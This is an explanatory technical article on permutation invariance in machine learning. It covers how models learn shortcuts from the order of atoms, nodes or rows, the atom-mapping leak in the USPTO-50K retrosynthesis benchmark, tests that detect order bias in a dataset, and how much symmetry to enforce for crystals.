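# Permutation invariance as a way to stop models learning from the order of tokens in structured data

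## How a model comes to depend on the order of its input

A function is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs doesn't change its output, as with the sum of a list of numbers. In machine learning, this property matters most for data with no order of its own, such as the atoms of a molecule or crystal, the nodes of a network and, in most cases, the rows of a table. A computer still has to store these elements in some order, and a model may come to rely on that order. It can then do well on its own dataset but fail when another program writes the same molecule with its atoms in a different order.

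### One molecule, many lists

A permutation is a reordering of a list, and a list of n elements has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 permutations. Ethanol has three heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen, which chemical software usually leaves out): a carbon at one end, a carbon in the middle and an oxygen at the other end. These can be listed in 3! = 6 orders. A molecule with twenty heavy atoms, a common size for a drug, has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders.

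Most current models take their input as tokens, small units such as a character, a piece of a word or a single atom, and turn each token into a vector of numbers. Serialisation means writing a structure that has no order, such as a molecule, as a sequence of tokens. Chemists commonly use SMILES, a notation that lists atoms by symbol in the order of a walk along the bonds, with brackets around side branches. For ethanol, a walk from the end carbon gives CCO, one from the oxygen gives OCC, and one from the middle carbon can give C(O)C, and all three strings are correct. The chapter *SMILES* in the manual of Daylight, a chemical software company, shows an algorithm that reduces OCC, C(O)C and two other spellings to the single string CCO. A canonical order is one that a fixed rule computes for each object in this way.

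General graphs (nodes joined by edges) leave the writer even more freedom. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) separate three choices in writing a graph as text: how to number the nodes, how to arrange the edges, and what syntax to use. If ethanol is written as a list of numbered atoms and bonds, there are 6 ways to number the atoms, 2 orders for the two bonds, and 2 directions for each bond (4 combinations in all). That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 different texts for one small molecule, before any change of syntax.

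### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be a list of a molecule's atoms with their positions, and let Px be the same list reordered by a permutation P. The energy is a single number for the whole molecule and doesn't depend on the order of the list, so a model f that predicts it should be permutation invariant, meaning that f(Px) = f(x) for every P.

Forces need a different condition, because each atom has its own force. If the oxygen atom moves from third to first in the input, its force should move from third to first in the output. This condition, f(Px) = P f(x), is called permutation equivariance. Invariance would be wrong here, because the first row of the output would hold the same force whichever atom came first in the input. The textbook chapter *Input Data & Equivariances* notes that averaging equivariant outputs over the atoms gives an invariant output.

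A graph's adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i, column j when nodes i and j share an edge. For ethanol, with the nodes ordered end carbon, middle carbon, oxygen, the matrix has rows 010, 101 and 010. If the middle carbon comes first, the rows become 011, 100 and 100. Renumbering the nodes reorders the rows and columns in the same way, which turns A into PAPᵀ (Pᵀ is P with rows and columns exchanged), so an invariant graph model satisfies f(PAPᵀ) = f(A).

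### Order as a shortcut

A model without these guarantees could still learn from its data to ignore order, but training often doesn't require it to. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term shortcut learning for a pattern that researchers already knew by many names. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to harder conditions.

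In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. The training images could be classified by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which of these rules a network learns depends on its architecture, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and its optimiser. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using the location rule. They also warn that more data rarely eliminates shortcuts.

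A model can use an element's position in a list as a shortcut, just as it can use an object's location in an image. An order shortcut is a rule that predicts well on a dataset only because of how that dataset orders its elements.

Sometimes the order correlates with the label, the answer that the model has to predict. Suppose the task is to find the node with the most edges, and the dataset always numbers that node last. A model can then name the last node without counting edges. Herbst and colleagues give this as an extreme case, and they found a milder one in Erdős, a benchmark of graph problems for language models. One Erdős task uses graphs whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. The solver must pick as many edges as possible without using a node twice. Erdős always numbers each group consecutively, nodes 1 to x and nodes x + 1 to n, so a model can guess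 the groups from the numbering instead of working them out from the edges. When the researchers randomly renumbered the nodes of each test graph ten times, performance on this task dropped for G1, a pair of language models fine-tuned on Erdős problems.

Across the benchmark, renumbering affected G1's accuracy more than that of the Qwen models it is based on. On tasks with numerical answers, however, G1's outputs generally varied less between numberings than Qwen's did, which Herbst and colleagues attribute mainly to better reasoning and not to any general invariance. Numbering also leaks information in chemistry data. *Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* (2020) reports that in a standard dataset for retrosynthesis, the task of working backwards from a product to its starting materials, the product atom numbered 1 is part of the change in about 75% of reactions.

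In other cases the order has no link to the label but reveals structure that the model should have worked out from other inputs. In the strings CCO and OCC, atoms listed next to each other are bonded. A model could learn to treat neighbours in the list as neighbours in the molecule, without using the bond information. This rule fails on C(O)C, where the second and third atoms, the oxygen and the end carbon, are not bonded.

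*TABASCO* (2025), which presents a generator of three-dimensional molecules, deliberately uses this regularity. Atoms close together in a SMILES string are often close together in space, so the model receives each atom's place in the string as an extra input. The paper's hypothesis is that this helps the model lay out a rough scaffold early in generation. This information helps as long as molecules arrive in the familiar order. But that order comes from the software that wrote the string, and a model can become dependent on that software, as Frank, Ripken and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* when they permuted the atoms.

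### Where order enters a model

For a model to learn a shortcut from the order of its input, its design must also let that order affect the output. The simplest such design flattens the input, so that all the atoms' numbers form one long vector and each entry has its own weight. *Input Data & Equivariances* uses the example of butane, which has 14 atoms, each described by 5 numbers (three coordinates and two markers for the element). A small network with random weights gives an energy of −8.26. Swapping two carbon atoms in the list leaves the molecule unchanged but changes the output to −5.55. Because the network is untrained, this dependence on order comes from its design alone.

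A recurrent network's output can depend on input order because the network takes one token at a time and updates a running summary, h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t). It adds carbon, carbon and then oxygen for CCO, but adds oxygen first for OCC, so the two final states can differ.

The Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is a less obvious case, because its core operation ignores order. In self-attention, the layer computes a score for every pair of tokens from their two vectors, turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax), and outputs a weighted sum over all tokens. With the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and leaving out a constant scale, the output is softmax(XMXᵀ)XW, where M and W hold learned weights. Now replace X with PX:

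- The scores become P(XMXᵀ)Pᵀ, the old scores with rows and columns shuffled.
- The softmax works on each row separately, so it keeps this form.
- The next factor is PXW, and PᵀP cancels, which leaves P times the old output.

*Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) gives this derivation for a single attention unit, and Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, state the result for a full Transformer encoder. Bare attention is therefore equivariant, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) concludes that such a network cannot solve any task in which a sequence and its reorderings require different answers. This rules out most of language, where "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things.

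Designers therefore add a positional encoding to each token to mark its place in the sequence. This is usually a vector p_i added to the token in position i. In CCO the oxygen receives p_3, and in OCC it receives p_1, so the model processes a different vector for the same atom. The encoder theorem still holds, but only for tokens that already carry their encodings. Xu and colleagues shuffle the tokens after this step, so their result does not show that the complete model is insensitive to the order of its raw input.

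In graph models, "positional encodings" often means something different: encodings computed from the graph itself, for instance from random walks along its edges. *GraViti* (Bresson, Divriotis and colleagues, 2026) uses them for molecules. These encodings describe where an atom sits in the molecule, so they stay with the atom when the list is reordered, and the model remains equivariant. Only encodings of an atom's place in the list let a model use the order as a shortcut.

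Leaving out positional encodings does not always stop a model from depending on order. Autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time from the tokens before it, use a causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The oxygen can therefore use information from all three atoms in CCO but only from itself in OCC. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers successfully trained such models without positional encodings.

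*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) concludes that models can do without positional encodings if they have several layers, but not if they have only one. Without them, a single layer's output at the last token is a weighted sum over everything before it, and swapping two earlier tokens leaves that sum unchanged. In a second layer, the earlier tokens already carry different vectors, because each has summed over a different stretch of the sequence. Deleting the positional encodings from a GPT-style model therefore does not make it permutation invariant.

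A model can also learn order from the loss on its output. In *GraViti*, Bresson and colleagues train an autoencoder, a model that compresses a molecule into one vector and then rebuilds the molecule from it. Their loss compares predicted atom i with target atom i. If the target is CCO and the model returns the atoms as OCC, it has rebuilt ethanol correctly, but two of its three atoms count as wrong. Training with this loss pushes the model to reproduce the dataset's order as well as the molecule. The effect is milder than that of an order-dependent input, because the encoder is invariant and the finished model therefore accepts a new molecule's atoms in any order.

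### Why ordinary test scores hide the problem

The standard way to test a model is to split one dataset at random, train on the larger part and measure accuracy on the rest. Both parts then share the same ordering convention, so the test can't show whether the model relies on it. In Geirhos and colleagues' example of stars and moons, the location rule and the shape rule score the same on test images drawn like the training images. Telling the rules apart requires test images that differ systematically from the training images.

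The convention can also be easy to overlook. PubChem, a large public database of molecules, stores each molecule's atoms in an order set by a commercial toolkit. RDKit, a widely used open-source toolkit, keeps the atom order of the string it reads. The commercial toolkit's convention therefore passes into the training and test files without anyone choosing it.

Bresson and colleagues showed that a model can do well on an ordinary test while depending on the order of its input. In their autoencoder for PubChem molecules of up to 16 heavy atoms, they replaced the encodings based on the graph with encodings of each atom's place in the list. On the ordinary test, the share of molecules rebuilt without a single error rose from 99.50% to 99.95%. When they randomly shuffled the atoms of the input molecules, the altered model rebuilt none of them correctly, and in a sample of 2,048 molecules, 65%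 of its outputs were not valid molecules. Because one wrong bond counts as failure, a score of zero could include near misses. But the invalid outputs show that most of the failures were not just correct molecules with their atoms listed in another order.

Anyone choosing between the two versions by test accuracy would have picked the one that fails. Herbst and colleagues likewise argue against judging graph reasoning in language models only by accuracy in one fixed format. Users also cannot always fix an order-dependent model by sorting new molecules into the training order. The orders in PubChem and in QM9, a standard set of about 130,000 small molecules, come from closed-source software and cannot be reliably reproduced without access to it.

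## Checking whether a dataset's order gives away the answer

Ordinary test scores can hide an order shortcut, so it helps to check the dataset for one before training. The best-documented case is in chemistry, where an order shortcut inflated published results on a standard benchmark.

### The atom numbers in USPTO-50K

USPTO-50K is a set of about 50,000 reactions from US patents, classified into ten reaction types. It is the most popular benchmark for single-step retrosynthesis, the task of predicting a product's immediate reactants. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test products for which the model's first suggestion matches the recorded reactants.

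Each reaction comes with an atom mapping, which numbers the atoms of the product and puts the same numbers on the corresponding atoms of the reactants. A program compares the numbered molecules to find which bonds changed and which atoms gained or lost hydrogen. Researchers use these changes, which *Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* calls edits, as training labels. Making a mapping requires knowing both the reactants and the product, but a chemist who uses the finished model has only the product. Any trace of the mapping in the model's input is therefore information from the answer.

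In USPTO-50K, the trace is the numbering shortcut mentioned earlier, in which atom 1 is part of the edit in about 75% of reactions. *Retrosynthesis Prediction via Search in (Hyper) Graph* (Lan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reaction centre, the part of the product that changes, has only one or two atoms in 94% of test reactions. For these reactions, a random guess in a product with 20 heavy atoms would find a reacting atom 5 to 10% of the time, far less often than always naming atom 1, which also requires no chemistry.

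Atom-map numbers can influence a model even after someone deletes them, because they also affect the order of the atoms. SMILES puts each map number in brackets with its atom. If the numbering starts at the reacting atom, the product ethanol might appear as [OH:1][CH2:2][CH3:3] when the oxygen reacts and as [CH3:1][CH2:2][OH:3] when the end carbon reacts. Deleting the numbers leaves OCC and CCO, so a model could still identify the reacting atom from the first letter. A graph built from the string with RDKit keeps the same atom order.

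Canonicalisation gives each molecule a single string, so it should remove this signal if it happens after the map numbers are deleted. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, trace flawed results on USPTO-50K to RDKit's canonical order, which unexpectedly depends on whether the molecule still carries map numbers. A script that canonicalises before deleting the numbers can therefore leave the string in an order influenced by the mapping.

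### RetroXpert's scores and the repair

One of the affected models was RetroXpert, which Yan, Ding and colleagues presented in 2020. It works in two stages. First, a graph network predicts which bonds of the product to break, splitting it into fragments called synthons. A Transformer then takes the product and the synthons as SMILES strings and generates the reactants.

| Top-1 accuracy on USPTO-50K | Reaction type given | Reaction type not given |
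|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result, as cited by Yan and colleagues | 63.2% | 52.6% |
| RetroXpert as first published | 70.4% | 65.5% |
| RetroXpert after correction | 62.1% | 50.4% |

RetroXpert first scored 7 and 13 points above the best earlier method, but its corrected scores are slightly below that method's. The drop is larger when the model doesn't receive the reaction type, probably because a hint about where the reaction happens helps more when the model has less other information. *Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* took the corrected scores from the RetroXpert team's website, after the team reported that the leak had affected its results. Lan and colleagues list the same figures. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, also records the leak, listing "canonical_product" as the default branch of RetroXpert's code.

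Yan and colleagues wrote that all their reactions were in canonical SMILES. They also added 28,000 training examples with the synthons reversed, because they wanted the second stage to produce the same reactants whichever synthon came first. But reversing the synthons doesn't change the order of atoms within each string.

*Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* repairs the dataset as follows:

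1. Delete the atom numbers from the product and convert it to a canonical SMILES string.
2. Number the product's atoms again, in the order in which they appear in that string.
3. Match the old product against the new one, atom by atom, to find which old number corresponds to which new number.
4. Change the numbers of the reactant atoms accordingly.

The mapping can still be used to work out labels, but the new numbers depend only on the product. GraphRetro, the model in the same paper, reaches 53.7% on the repaired data without the reaction type and 63.9% with it. Maziarz and colleagues give a shorter rule for testing a model, which is to remove the mapping from the input molecules and then canonicalise them again.

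The order can still be informative after either procedure. For example, reacting atoms might tend to come late in canonical strings, and a model could learn this. Anyone can compute the canonical order of a new product, so the model could still use that rule in practice, but it could not use a rule based on the original numbers.

Work from 2026 still uses orders that come from atom mappings, sometimes on purpose. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts a reaction-centre atom first and orders the others by distance from it. During training, the mapping supplies the centre. For a new product, a separate network predicts the centre from the product alone, so the method doesn't leak. Its top-1 accuracy on USPTO-50K is 61.2%, or 71.1% when the researchers supply the true centre. On the larger USPTO-Full dataset, supplying the true centre raises accuracy from 51.3%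 to 63.4%. These gains of 10 and 12 points show how much a leaked order could raise the accuracy of a model able to use it.

*Representation-Guided Discrete Molecular Graph Retrosynthesis* (2026) describes how an existing model, RetroBridge, sorts the reactant atoms by map number and then shuffles them, which removes the signal from their order. *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation* (2026) covers the opposite task, predicting products from reactants. Its pipeline replaces the dataset's noisy mapping with a new one computed by RXNMapper, and keeps the new mapping for the model because the training targets depend on it. A kept mapping leaks the answer only if the numbers, or an order based on them, affect the model's input at test time, and it is worth checking for this whenever a pipeline keeps one.

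### A baseline that receives only the order

The easiest check is to train a predictor on the elements' positions alone, without their content, and see whether it beats chance. One such baseline always names atom 1. Counting how often atom 1 is the right answer in the training set would have exposed the problem in USPTO-50K.

This works best when the label points to an element, such as the atom that reacts or the node with the most edges:

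1. Count how often each position holds the right element in the training data.
2. Predict the most frequent position for every test example, and record the accuracy.
3. Shuffle all the examples, moving each label along with its element, and repeat the first two steps.

Any accuracy lost in the shuffled run came from the stored order. The comparison is necessary because chance accuracy depends on the length of the list. A blind guess is right a third of the time with three atoms and a twentieth of the time with twenty. Counting positions from both ends also helps. If a dataset always puts the correct node last, that node may be number 8 in one graph and number 30 in another, so a count from the front could miss the pattern.

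A small Transformer can find less obvious rules. It receives the same blank token at every position, plus a positional encoding, and predicts a label for each position. Herbst and colleagues examined Erdős graphs in which each of two groups of nodes is numbered consecutively. On these graphs, such a Transformer could learn to assign low-numbered nodes to one group and high-numbered nodes to the other.

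A chance-level result from this baseline doesn't rule out an informative order. When the label belongs to the whole object, such as a molecule's energy, the baseline can use only the length of the list, because the content has been removed. The order could still reveal the label, for instance if ethanol-like molecules were written as OCC when they dissolved well and as CCO when they didn't, but detecting this requires describing where each element has ended up. The baseline also misses orders that reveal structure rather than the label, such as a list in which adjacent atoms are usually bonded.

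### Telling stored examples from reordered ones

A more general test is to ask whether the dataset prefers some orders over others at all. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, do this with a two-sample classifier test, which trains a network to tell two sets of data apart. It needs no labels from the original task. For permutations, it works like this:

1. Take separate training and test sets, and randomly divide each into two equal halves.
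2. In one half, reorder every example with a permutation drawn uniformly at random. Leave the other half as it was.
3. Label the untouched examples 0 and the reordered ones 1.
4. Train a small network to predict these labels, and report its accuracy on the test set.

If all orders are equally common in the dataset, shuffling doesn't change the distribution, so no network can reliably tell shuffled objects from unshuffled ones with more than 50% accuracy. If the dataset stores every object in one recognisable order, the accuracy approaches 100%.

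Suppose a single object has r possible orders, and the dataset uses order i with probability θ_i. Shuffling gives each order probability 1/r. The best classifier answers "reordered" when 1/r is larger than θ_i and "stored" otherwise, so it is wrong only when an order came from the less likely source. Since half of the examples come from each source, the best achievable accuracy for that object is 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θ_i), summed over all r orders.

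If the dataset uses m of the orders equally often and never uses the rest, each of the m orders contributes 1/r to the sum and the others contribute nothing. The classifier's accuracy is then 1 − m/(2r). It makes a mistake only when a random shuffle produces one of the m orders that the dataset uses.

Ethanol's three heavy atoms can be listed in r = 6 orders. If the dataset always uses one of them, the best accuracy is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. With two equally common orders it is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83, and with all six equally common it is 0.5. If the orders are used unevenly, the best accuracy falls between 0.5 and 0.92. For example, if half the copies of ethanol use the order CCO and the rest are split equally among the other five, it is 1 − (1/6 + 5 × 0.1)/2, or about 0.67.

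Lawrence and colleagues checked the formula on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 90-degree rotations instead of permutations. There are four possible orientations and the digits normally appear in only one, so the ceiling is 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%, which their network reached.

Almost all of their other experiments also concern rotations, including those on molecules and most of those on materials. The 98.3% score for QM9 shows that its molecules have preferred orientations in space, and the 99.3% for OC20, a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, means something similar. Neither score measures anything about the order of the atoms.

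The one exception involves crystals written as text. Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to generate them and noticed that shuffling the atoms in the training data made the model worse, even though the order should not matter. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the atoms were listed according to a convention. They trained a classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to tell the original texts from texts with permuted atoms, and it was right 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that the atoms have a preferred order, but it doesn't show that the order gives away any particular property of the crystals.

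### Adapting the test to permutations

The most important change when applying the test to atom order is to give the classifier access to that order, through positional encodings or some other means, even if the model for the real task will have no such access. A permutation-invariant classifier will score 50% on any dataset, however rigid its order.

The ceiling also differs from object to object. There are infinitely many rotations in three dimensions, so perfect accuracy is possible in principle. A list of two elements has only two orders, so the best possible accuracy is 0.75 even if the dataset always uses the same one. For a dataset with equal numbers of two-, three- and four-element lists, each in a single fixed order, the ceiling is the average of 0.75, 0.92 and 0.98, or about 0.88. Identical elements lower it further. If the input gives only the chemical symbols of ethanol's atoms,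 swapping the two carbons changes nothing, so r is 3 instead of 6 and the ceiling for one stored order drops from 0.92 to 0.83.

For larger objects, however, a high score doesn't imply that the dataset uses a single canonical order. A molecule with 20 heavy atoms has so many possible orders that the ceiling would be indistinguishable from 100% even if the dataset used a million of them equally often. A dataset of randomly chosen SMILES strings could also score close to 100%, because a random shuffle of the atoms will rarely follow the bonds as a SMILES string does.

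A real network may also score below the highest possible score. Lawrence and colleagues found that network size mattered little on QM9, where networks with 27,000 to 3.2 million parameters scored between 98.0% and 98.7%. They also ran controls that are easy to copy for permutations. The score was 50.0% on a fully randomised version of QM9 and 99.9% on a version they had deliberately aligned. If a shuffled copy of a dataset scores well above 50%, something is wrong with the test.

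For small datasets, where a score of 55% might be luck, they describe a significance test. The researcher repeats the procedure many times, each time after randomly transforming every example, and counts how often the accuracy exceeds the average accuracy on the real data. The p-value is one plus this count, divided by one plus the number of repetitions. With their 20 repetitions, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a stricter threshold requires more repetitions.

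A score near 50% isn't always reassuring either. In a toy dataset of points on two interleaved spirals, the researchers gave each spiral its own height, so that height alone revealed the label. The classifier could have reached 75% at telling original points from points with randomly changed heights, but it stayed at 50%. To notice that a point was at the wrong height, it would first have had to do the hard task of working out which spiral the point belonged to without relying on its height.

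The leak in USPTO-50K is of the same kind. A classifier can detect that atom 1 is usually a reacting atom only if it can recognise reacting atoms. It might well score high on those strings, but by using other regularities, such as bonded atoms standing next to each other. The classifier test can't replace the order-only baseline, which finds the leak at once because it uses the labels.

### Measuring whether the order predicts the label

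A dataset can have a strongly preferred order that is irrelevant to the task. Lawrence and colleagues therefore add a task-dependent metric, which measures how well a network can predict the label from an object's orientation alone. For each example x, a small network with fixed random weights computes c(x), a description of the object's orientation. This network's design guarantees that c(x) turns with the object. A second small network then learns to predict the label from c(x).

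They repeat this after rotating every example at random, which destroys any link between orientation and label. The metric is the test loss with random rotations divided by the test loss without them. A value near 1 means that the orientation is of no use for predicting the label, and larger values mean that it helps. (For tasks scored by accuracy, they turn the fraction upside down.)

As a check, they rotated the molecules in the QM7b dataset so that every dipole moment, a vector describing how a molecule's charge is distributed, pointed along the same axis. The metric for predicting the dipole was then about 3.5, compared with 1.03 for the original orientations. For three properties in the QM9 dataset, it was between 1.02 and 1.05, even though the classifier test had shown that the molecules were almost perfectly aligned. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes in 40 categories, orientation alone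 gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. The researchers have not established how high the metric must be for the orientation information to matter, but they do analyse mathematically when discarding it harms accuracy.

They did not apply this metric to the order of atoms, but it can be adapted. For permutations, c(x) has to describe the stored order relative to a reference. The canonical order is a convenient reference, provided that the toolkit computes it after the mapping is removed. If the reference for ethanol is CCO, with its atoms ranked 1, 2 and 3, the stored form OCC becomes the list 3, 2, 1. A small network then predicts the label from these ranks alone, first for the stored orders and then for shuffled ones. Unlike the order-only baseline, this test also works for labels that belong to the whole molecule. The length of the list may help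 the network, but it helps equally in both runs.

This check shares some of the metric's weaknesses. The result depends on the reference, because a link between order and label that is simple relative to one reference may look like noise relative to another. Equivalent atoms in symmetric molecules, such as the two ends of propane, have no natural ranking, so it is safest to break these ties at random. Long lists bring a risk of overfitting, because the ranks of 20 atoms can be almost unique to one molecule and a large network could use them to memorise the labels. This is a good reason to keep the network small and compare only test losses.

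Lawrence and colleagues also tried a version in which a network distinguishes matching pairs of orientation and label from mismatched ones. On QM9 its accuracy ranged from 68% to 89% depending on the networks' sizes, so they preferred the ratio of losses, which stayed close to 1 throughout.

A high ratio shows that the order carries information about the label, but not whether a model should use it. Orientation helps tell a handwritten 6 from a 9, and will still do so for new digits. The atom numbers in USPTO-50K help only because someone already knew the reactants. The metric can't separate these cases, so researchers also have to find out how the order came about and whether new data will have it too.

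## Deciding which orders are arbitrary and which carry information

The tests in the previous section can show that some orders are more common than others in a dataset. Deciding which orders a model should ignore also requires knowing what the data mean. A model that ignores too few reorderings can still learn a shortcut based on order, while one that ignores too many treats different objects as the same.

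The reorderings that never change the answer form a mathematical group, because doing two of them in a row, or undoing one, also leaves the answer unchanged. The largest such group on n elements is the symmetric group S_n, which contains all n! permutations. Invariance to a few reorderings can imply invariance to many others. For example, if swapping two neighbouring elements never changes a model's output, then no reordering does, because repeated swaps of neighbours can produce any order.

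### Atoms and interchangeable units

All n! orders of a molecule's n atoms are arbitrary, as long as everything known about each atom moves with it. Suppose a file lists ethanol as end carbon, middle carbon and oxygen, with bonds 1–2 and 2–3. Moving the oxygen to second place is harmless if the program also renumbers the bonds. If it doesn't, the file describes a chain of carbon, oxygen and carbon, which is dimethyl ether, a different substance.

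Some tasks fix part of the description in advance, which leaves fewer allowed permutations. *Fast Organic Crystal Structure Prediction with Unit Cell Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model that takes a crystal's atoms and bonds and predicts where the atoms sit. The atoms and bonds come in a fixed order, so two atoms can trade positions only if this description doesn't distinguish them. The allowed permutations are the automorphisms of the molecular graph, which are the reorderings that leave every atom's features and every bond unchanged.

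The only automorphism of ethanol's three heavy atoms leaves every atom in place, while propane's two end carbons can be swapped. With hydrogens included, 3! × 2! = 12 of the 9! = 362,880 permutations of ethanol's atoms are automorphisms, because the hydrogens on each carbon are interchangeable. Whole molecules can also be interchangeable. If a crystal's unit cell (the block of atoms that repeats in all directions) holds four ethanol molecules, 4! = 24 of the 12! (about 479 million) permutations of their heavy atoms are automorphisms.

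### Tables and text

The rows and columns of a table can be reordered without changing its meaning, but the individual cells cannot be shuffled freely. A table with three rows, one per patient, and two columns has 3! × 2! = 12 row and column orderings. Its six cells have 6! = 720 permutations, most of which would mix up different patients' data.

Whether a table's rows and columns can be reordered harmlessly depends on the data. The order of patients in a medical table is usually arbitrary, but the order of hourly measurements shows when each one happened. If a column records the time, the rows can be shuffled without losing that information. Columns can also be shuffled if their names move with them, but a model that tells height from weight only by position would confuse the two.

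Words in a sentence carry no such label, so their order has to show who bit whom. Even so, language models can learn to ignore it. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, start from earlier findings that BERT, an early Transformer language model, often gives the same confident answer after someone scrambles the words. Their method, Forced Invalidation, trains for sensitivity to order:

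1. Cut training texts into pieces of one, two or three words and shuffle the pieces.
2. Label the shuffled texts "invalid", and add as many of them as there are ordinary examples.
3. Train the model on both, with "invalid" as an additional answer.

On tasks in question answering, inference and grammar, models trained with Forced Invalidation flagged 92 to 100% of shuffled texts as invalid, and at most about 3% of ordinary ones. A model could do this by spotting odd word combinations, without using word order to understand normal sentences. A harder test uses pairs such as "The judge near the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept", where the second sentence repeats part of the first but doesn't follow from it. Standard BERT correctly rejected 0.6% of such inferences. Forced Invalidation raised this to 38%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

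The method also failed on one task, SWAG, in which a model chooses the most likely of four endings to a story. Shuffling the opening sentence still had little effect on the model's answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that a model could choose the right ending 60% of the time without the opening sentence, so training put little pressure on it to learn from that sentence's word order.

### Handedness in SMILES strings

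A SMILES string mixes arbitrary and meaningful order. The choice of starting atom is arbitrary, but the position of each symbol determines the bonds. Swapping the last two letters of CCO (ethanol) gives COC (dimethyl ether). *UAlign* (2024), which presents a retrosynthesis model, describes the possible atom orders as depth-first searches, which follow one branch to its end before returning to the next. For ethanol's C, C and O, four of the six orders are possible, since a search that starts at either end must visit the middle carbon next.

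The order of an atom's neighbours can also encode handedness. A carbon atom with four different neighbours can have two arrangements that are mirror images of each other. SMILES distinguishes them with the marks @ and @@. In F[C@](Cl)(Br)I, @ means that, seen from the fluorine, the chlorine, bromine and iodine run anticlockwise in the order listed, while @@ would mean that they run clockwise.

If a program swaps the chlorine and bromine to give F[C@](Br)(Cl)I, every bond is still correct, but the string now describes the mirror-image molecule. To describe the original, the program must also change @ to @@. A second swap would require changing @@ back to @. Of the 24 possible orders of the four neighbours, 12 need @ and 12 need @@.

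Shuffling a string token by token can therefore produce an invalid string, a different molecule or the right molecule with the wrong handedness. The safe method is to work on the graph:

1. Read the string into a chemistry toolkit, which builds the molecular graph.
2. Renumber the atoms at random.
3. Have the toolkit write a new string in an order based on this numbering, so that it works out the marks again.
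4. Convert the old and new strings to canonical form and check that they match.

The same problem can arise in a graph model that stores @ or @@ as a feature of the atom. The mark has no meaning without the neighbour order it refers to, so a program that changes this order must update the mark.

### How much symmetry to enforce in crystals

Most graph networks for crystals, like those for molecules, are equivariant to all permutations of the atoms. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Crystal Structures*, argue that this is too restrictive. A crystal's atoms form a regular grid, and a network that treats them as an unordered collection can recover the grid only from positions or distances. A model that is equivariant to a smaller group of permutations shares fewer weights between atoms, so it can represent more functions.

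They also point out that permutation-equivariant networks give equal outputs for equal inputs. For example, two identical atoms in neighbouring unit cells would get the same prediction, even though they may behave differently in a magnetic material.

Their alternative works on a block of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 unit cells and labels each atom with its cell. It separates reordering the cells from reordering the atoms within a cell, and applies the same reordering of atoms in every cell. With two atoms per cell, the block has 16 atoms and 16!, or about 2 × 10^13, permutations. Allowing any order of the cells and any order within a cell leaves 8! × 2! = 80,640. A stricter version allows only the symmetries that all crystal grids share, which are shifts and inversion through a point. In a block this small, these give only 8 orders of the cells, or 8 × 2 = 16 permutations in all.

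Kaba and Ravanbakhsh tested both versions on the Materials Project, a large database of computed material properties. They also retrained CGCNN, an existing graph network that respects all permutations, on the same data.

| Mean absolute error | All permutations (CGCNN) | Any order of cells | Only shared grid symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (eV per atom) | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.052 |
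| Fermi energy (eV) | 0.307 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Magnetic moment (Bohr magnetons per atom) | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Band gap (eV) | 0.399 | 0.390 | 0.44 |

The middle version had the lowest error on all four properties, though its lead over CGCNN on formation energy and band gap is within the reported uncertainty. CGCNN also has a different design, so the choice of group may not explain the whole difference. Comparing the two new versions is fairer, and the one with more symmetry did better. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh conclude that slightly too much symmetry is better than too little on this dataset, but they expect the more expressive version to benefit from more data.

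The result supports only a limited form of the argument. If a crystal's atoms are reordered together with their positions, the list still describes the same crystal, so ignoring its order is never physically wrong. The drawback is that ignoring the order limits what a particular network can represent.

*Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (Seong, Kim and Ahn, 2026) introduces MaskGXT, a model that predicts a crystal's structure from its chemical composition. MaskGXT also uses less than full permutation symmetry. It uses the atom order from *Multimodal Crystal Flow* (2026), which sorts atoms first by electronegativity (how strongly an element attracts electrons) and then by Wyckoff position (a label for the kind of site an atom occupies in the crystal).

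Sorting a crystal's atoms leaves some ties. Symmetry operations, such as rotations and reflections, map some atoms onto others, and atoms related this way form an orbit. The order of atoms within an orbit is arbitrary, as is the order of orbits that share an element and a Wyckoff position. During training, MaskGXT therefore shuffles tied orbits as whole units and the atoms within each orbit, with a probability of 0.5 for each example. For two tied orbits of four atoms each, this allows 2! × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of the 8! = 40,320 possible orders.

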